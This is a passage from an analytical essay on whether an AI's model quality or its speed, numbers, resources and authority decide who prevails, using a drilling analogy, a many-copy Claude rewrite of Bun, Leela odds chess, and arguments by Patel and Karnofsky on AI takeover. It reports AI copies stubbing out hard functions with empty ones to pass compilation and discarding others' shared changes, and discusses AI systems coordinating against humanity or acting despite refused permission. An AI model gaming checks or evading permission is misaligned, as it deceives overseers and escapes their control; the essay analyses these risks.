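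The participants were paid volunteers, and the persuaders were strangers to them. A friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts might do better than these human experts. People outside a study may also be unwilling to argue with an AI for 14 minutes, the typical length of the political conversations. But some may talk with the same AI every day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

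## Speed, numbers, resources and authority

Two sides with equally good models can still get different results if one is faster, as the experiment with a slowed AI persuader suggests. Differences in numbers, money, equipment and cooperation from other people can also affect their results.

Suppose two firms drill for water in the same valley using the same geological survey, which correctly gives each site a 30 per cent chance of water. Only the first firm to find water gets paid. If one firm drills two wells a month and the other drills one, the faster firm finds water first 54 per cent of the time and the slower firm 22 per cent. In the remaining cases they find it in the same month.

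If two firms are drilling for water, hiring a second crew would have the same effect as using a faster drill. (Speed and numbers also define two of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence.) Money lets a firm keep drilling after a dry well, and a longer drill lets it reach water that the other firm knows about but can't reach. The landowner's permission may matter most, because a firm cannot drill without it.

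These differences don't change the survey, but they affect which actions a firm can take. If two firms have the same model and one has all of the other's options plus a few more, it can do at least as well as the other. The exception is bargaining, where having fewer options sometimes helps.

### Repeated attempts

A firm that can afford only one well has a 30 per cent chance of finding water. If it can afford ten, and the wells succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten are dry is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so the firm has about a 97 per cent chance of finding water even though it knows nothing more about the valley.

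The wells may not be independent, however. Suppose there is an even chance that the valley has no water within reach, and that each well has a 60 per cent chance of striking water if there is any. A single well still succeeds 30 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten wells succeeds is now only about 50 per cent, because they all fail if the valley is dry.

Failure can also use up the resources needed to try again. If the wells are independent but each dry one has a 50 per cent chance of bankrupting the firm, a firm willing to drill ten wells has only a 46 per cent chance of success.

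| Wells planned | Independent | Half of all valleys dry | Half of all failures ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% | 44% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 46% |

Copies of one AI model are likely to resemble the wells in the third column because they have the same gaps in their knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's work on Erdős problems fits this pattern, since repeated attempts helped with only a few of them.

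### Moving Bun to another language

A large programming project shows many copies working together. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving the tool's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many memory errors. The work took 11 days in May 2026. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

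Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work. He ran about 50 *workflows*, in which copies of one model, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, repeated a cycle of writing and checking. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning, and another made the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies worked at once. The job would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

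The model was evidently a large part of why this worked. Bun's code and tests already existed, and Sumner had ruled out a rewrite because it would have halted other work for a year. Even with the new model, he did not expect the experiment to succeed until most of the tests began to pass. This supports the claim about model quality only on the broad reading, because programming skill includes knowing which changes work.

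Much of the speed came from parallel work. If all 64 copies had been busy for all 11 days, they would have done 704 days' work, which could have taken one copy nearly two years. That is longer than Sumner's estimate for the three engineers. The true figure is probably well below 704 days, because 64 was the peak and the copies sometimes got in each other's way. Early on, some ran commands that hid or discarded changes in files they shared with other copies, until Sumner banned those commands.

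The existing tests made it possible to trust the result. Sumner's team had written them in a third language, so the same tests could check both versions of Bun. Each full run made over a million checks, and the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the copies could divide among themselves. The old code also specified almost exactly what the new code had to do. A team inventing a new product would have no existing tests or old code to work from.

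Even with the checks, the copies needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which removed the errors without doing the work. He told the reviewing copies to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

Nineteen known faults got past both the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check in the Zig code also added a file to a list. The Rust version of the check runs only during testing, so the released program stopped adding the file. The reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code, and they may have missed such faults for the same reason the writers made them. They caught many other mistakes, so review by the same model is still useful.

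Nobody has repeated the project with a single copy of the model, a weaker model or no tests, so nobody knows how much each factor contributed. Each may have made little difference without the others. Sumner also has an interest in presenting the project favourably, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed one part of the account by examining his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which already contained the new version of Bun.

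### Chess with missing pieces

In chess at *odds*, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, so the results measure how much skill can make up for fewer resources. Since early 2024, the Leela project has run versions of its program on Lichess that play without a knight, a rook or a queen. The table combines estimates from Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The last column gives the international (FIDE) rating at which a person would be expected to score half the points against the program. Strong grandmasters are rated about 2600 and international masters about 2400.

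| Version | Minutes per player | Games | Evenly matched person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight odds, early 2024 | 1 | about 180 | beyond the human range |
| Knight odds, early 2024 | 3 to 5 | about 140 | 2700 |
| Knight odds, early 2024 | 5 or more, with longer increments | about 200 | 2630 |
| Knight odds, 2025 | 90 | 2 | 2600 |
| Rook odds, 2025 | 3 | 59 | 2909 |
| Rook odds, 2025 | 90 | 31 | 2321 |
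| Queen odds, 2025 | blitz (a few minutes) | – | about 2400 |

The early queen-odds version was much weaker. In games of five minutes or more, it played evenly with people rated about 1800 on Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than FIDE's. The versions improved a lot between 2024 and 2025, which explains why the rook-odds version did better in blitz than the older knight-odds version.

In fast games, the chess engine Leela is skilled enough to start without a rook and still beat even the best human players. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, a leading grandmaster, lost a blitz match 14–2 when Leela started each game without a knight, and another 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. He drew a match in *bullet*, which is even faster, when Leela started without its queen.

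Extra time helps a human opponent far more than it helps Leela. At rook odds, Leela's level was almost 600 points lower in 90-minute games than in three-minute games. A player who is a rook ahead can win by avoiding mistakes and trading pieces, but needs time to see the traps. In the Jerusalem tournament, nobody won with an accuracy below 97 per cent on Lichess's measure, and some people lost with over 90 per cent. The comparison between time controls is imperfect because the opponents differed, averaging a rating of 2714 in the blitz games and 2166 in Jerusalem.

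One set of results shows no effect of the time allowed per game. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports a month of scores for the knight-odds version, which won about 92 per cent of the points in both bullet and blitz and 93 per cent in longer games. However, the results include only 61 longer games, and the opponents' strength may have varied.

### Playing for human mistakes

An ordinary chess engine chooses its moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. This works well in an even game but poorly when the engine starts without its queen, because nearly every move loses against the best reply. Suppose one move sets a trap that people fall into 60 per cent of the time, while another loses slowly but surely. The engine rates both moves as lost, so its ratings give it little basis for choosing the trap.

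The odds versions therefore look for positions that people handle badly. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how Leela avoids exchanging pieces and steers towards unfamiliar pawn arrangements, even when this objectively worsens its position. Part of this approach, however, is good play from a bad position. Kaufman points out that avoiding even exchanges is sound against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by nine pieces to eight than by five to four.

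The project also needed new networks. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), its regular networks played worse as more pieces were missing, and sometimes seemed to play as if a missing bishop were still on the board. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says, with some uncertainty, that the new networks were trained against Maia, a set of networks that imitate human players.

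Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured how much the assumption about the opponent matters. With ordinary search at queen odds, Leela won 35 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25 per cent when it examined 20,000. The longer search found better replies for the opponent, so Leela rejected moves that would have worked against the weaker replies the opponent actually made. Joshi's method stops improving the predicted replies after a set amount of search but continues to search for Leela's own moves. With this method, Leela won 58 per cent at 800 positions and 82 per cent at 20,000.

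This is good evidence for model quality in the main sense, because the result depended on predicting what this opponent would do. More planning did harm when the prediction was wrong, as in the gridworld experiment.

*When do brains beat brawn in chess* describes an amateur rated about 1100 who played ordinary Stockfish, which started each game without one of its rooks. The amateur drew after about 20 games and won after about 30 more. Repeated attempts help most when, as here, a player can lose dozens of games without consequence.

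### What chess odds leave out

A rook in chess has no equivalent in money or military strength. Resources in chess are also unusually fixed. Neither side can earn another rook, buy a faster computer or call in an ally during the game, so a player who is behind has fewer ways to recover than a poor but capable firm. The side with more material also has fewer options than it would outside chess, since a person playing Leela cannot change the rules, ask another engine for help or switch the computer off.

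Leela also plays people one at a time, under rules that both sides follow, and can learn from over a million games. Somebody with a new plan for winning a war or dominating an industry gets no such practice. Even in chess, Leela has weaknesses. In the forum discussion that Kaufman started, an amateur describes playing 14 blitz games at rook odds and drawing five. In several of these draws, he locked the pawns together and moved his king back and forth until the position repeated.

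### Authority and trust

Outside chess, much of what a powerful person can do depends on other people's willingness to follow instructions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that this willingness matters more than individual intelligence. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of domains, much as Legg and Hutter do. Somebody pointed out that, by this definition, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would be the most intelligent people alive. Patel adds that nobody in history would have been more intelligent than Stalin. He concludes that he had really been defining power.

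In Patel's view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him authority. A change of president tests this, because the outgoing president loses command of the armed forces at noon on inauguration day but still knows everything he knew a minute earlier.

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals but strongly with success among nations. (Prosperity may also raise test scores, through better schools and health, so the correlation does not show how much intelligence contributes.) Patel therefore expects automated firms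 to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that people need each other but doubts that the same limit applies to AI. Human abilities are spread across different people, so a brilliant physicist may be hopeless with people, and a powerful politician may not see what physics makes possible. One AI could combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. The group would then have the collective intelligence that Patel says matters, without having to win its members' trust.

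The reply argues well that copies can cooperate, which Patel's examples do not cover. The Bun project suggests that they can, but not automatically, since the copies interfered with one another until someone changed their instructions. However, thousands of copies that trust one another still have no authority over anybody else. They could sign a lease or command an army only if people let them or if they found a way to do it without permission.

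### Human-level ability in large numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that numbers could give AI systems an advantage. He deliberately assumes systems with roughly human abilities that, for whatever reason, work together against humanity. Developing such a system, he argues, takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever develops the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a thousand times as many workers as Intel or Google employs, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

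The copies could then earn money to buy more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks people should worry about such a population even if none of its members were unusually clever.

If Karnofsky is right, an overwhelming advantage does not require a better model than the rival's. But his numbers depend heavily on what each copy costs to run. At customer prices, the Bun project cost at least $234 per copy per day, assuming all 64 copies were busy throughout. A hundred million copies at that price would cost more than $8 trillion a year. The developer's own costs would be lower and are likely to fall, but a system that needs a lot of computing to reach human level could have far fewer copies than Karnofsky assumes.

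*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* raises the further objection that nobody may know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers appearing within a year, and that many industries could not use them. It still treats a takeover as plausible, and does not treat such large numbers as essential to Karnofsky's conclusion.

### Whether a good model can bring the rest

People who think model quality explains everything would answer that people usually acquire money, equipment and allies by making good choices. A sufficiently good model would let its owner work out how to acquire them, even from a poor start. The reply to Patel takes this view. It argues that machines mainly lack the intelligence to understand the world, and that once they had it, they would eventually gain control over much of the world, provided they were "given the opportunity to do so".

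This answer has some merit. A firm that predicts demand well can make a profit, borrow against it and build a second factory, and an adviser who is repeatedly right gains influence. The chess engine Leela often wins back the material when it plays a rook down. Over enough time, a small lead in model quality could therefore become a large lead in everything else.

A system with a perfect model may know the best route to a goal but be unable to take it, or know that no route exists. A chess player with only a king against a king and queen can know every possible continuation and still have no way to win. The chess engine Leela can win games it starts without a queen because its human opponents make mistakes. Against perfect play it would lose those games, however well it understood the position.

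Even a good plan may take too long. Suppose an investor has $1,000, her rival has $1 million, and she knows the best available investment, which returns 20 per cent a year. She needs 38 years to reach $1 million, and 52 years to catch her rival if the rival's money grows by 5 per cent a year. To reach $1 million in five years, her money would have to grow almost fourfold every year. Better forecasts will not help her if no such investment exists. A long drug trial can also delay researchers who correctly predict its result.

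Permission is harder to assess, because a good model of people can help to obtain it. The drilling firm might predict which offer the landowner would accept, or it might predict that she would refuse every offer it could make. If she would refuse, the firm could still drill secretly at night, so her refusal limits the firm only if somebody would notice and stop it. How much a permission requirement restrains a capable AI system therefore depends partly on how well people enforce it.

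Money and position can also help someone get a better model. Sumner used Claude Fable 5 before its release while working for the company that made it. A rival with equally good engineers and tests presumably had to wait. If a better model can in turn bring its owner more resources, neither is obviously the real source of the advantage.

Researchers could test how much starting resources matter by giving the same AI system different amounts of money in a simulated economy. For example, starting some runs of Vending-Bench with $50 and others with $5,000 would show whether the poorer runs catch up, and how long they take. A simulation with only one vending machine would make catching up too easy, since the richer runs would soon have nothing left to buy. A better test would let the richer runs open more machines and take the best locations first.
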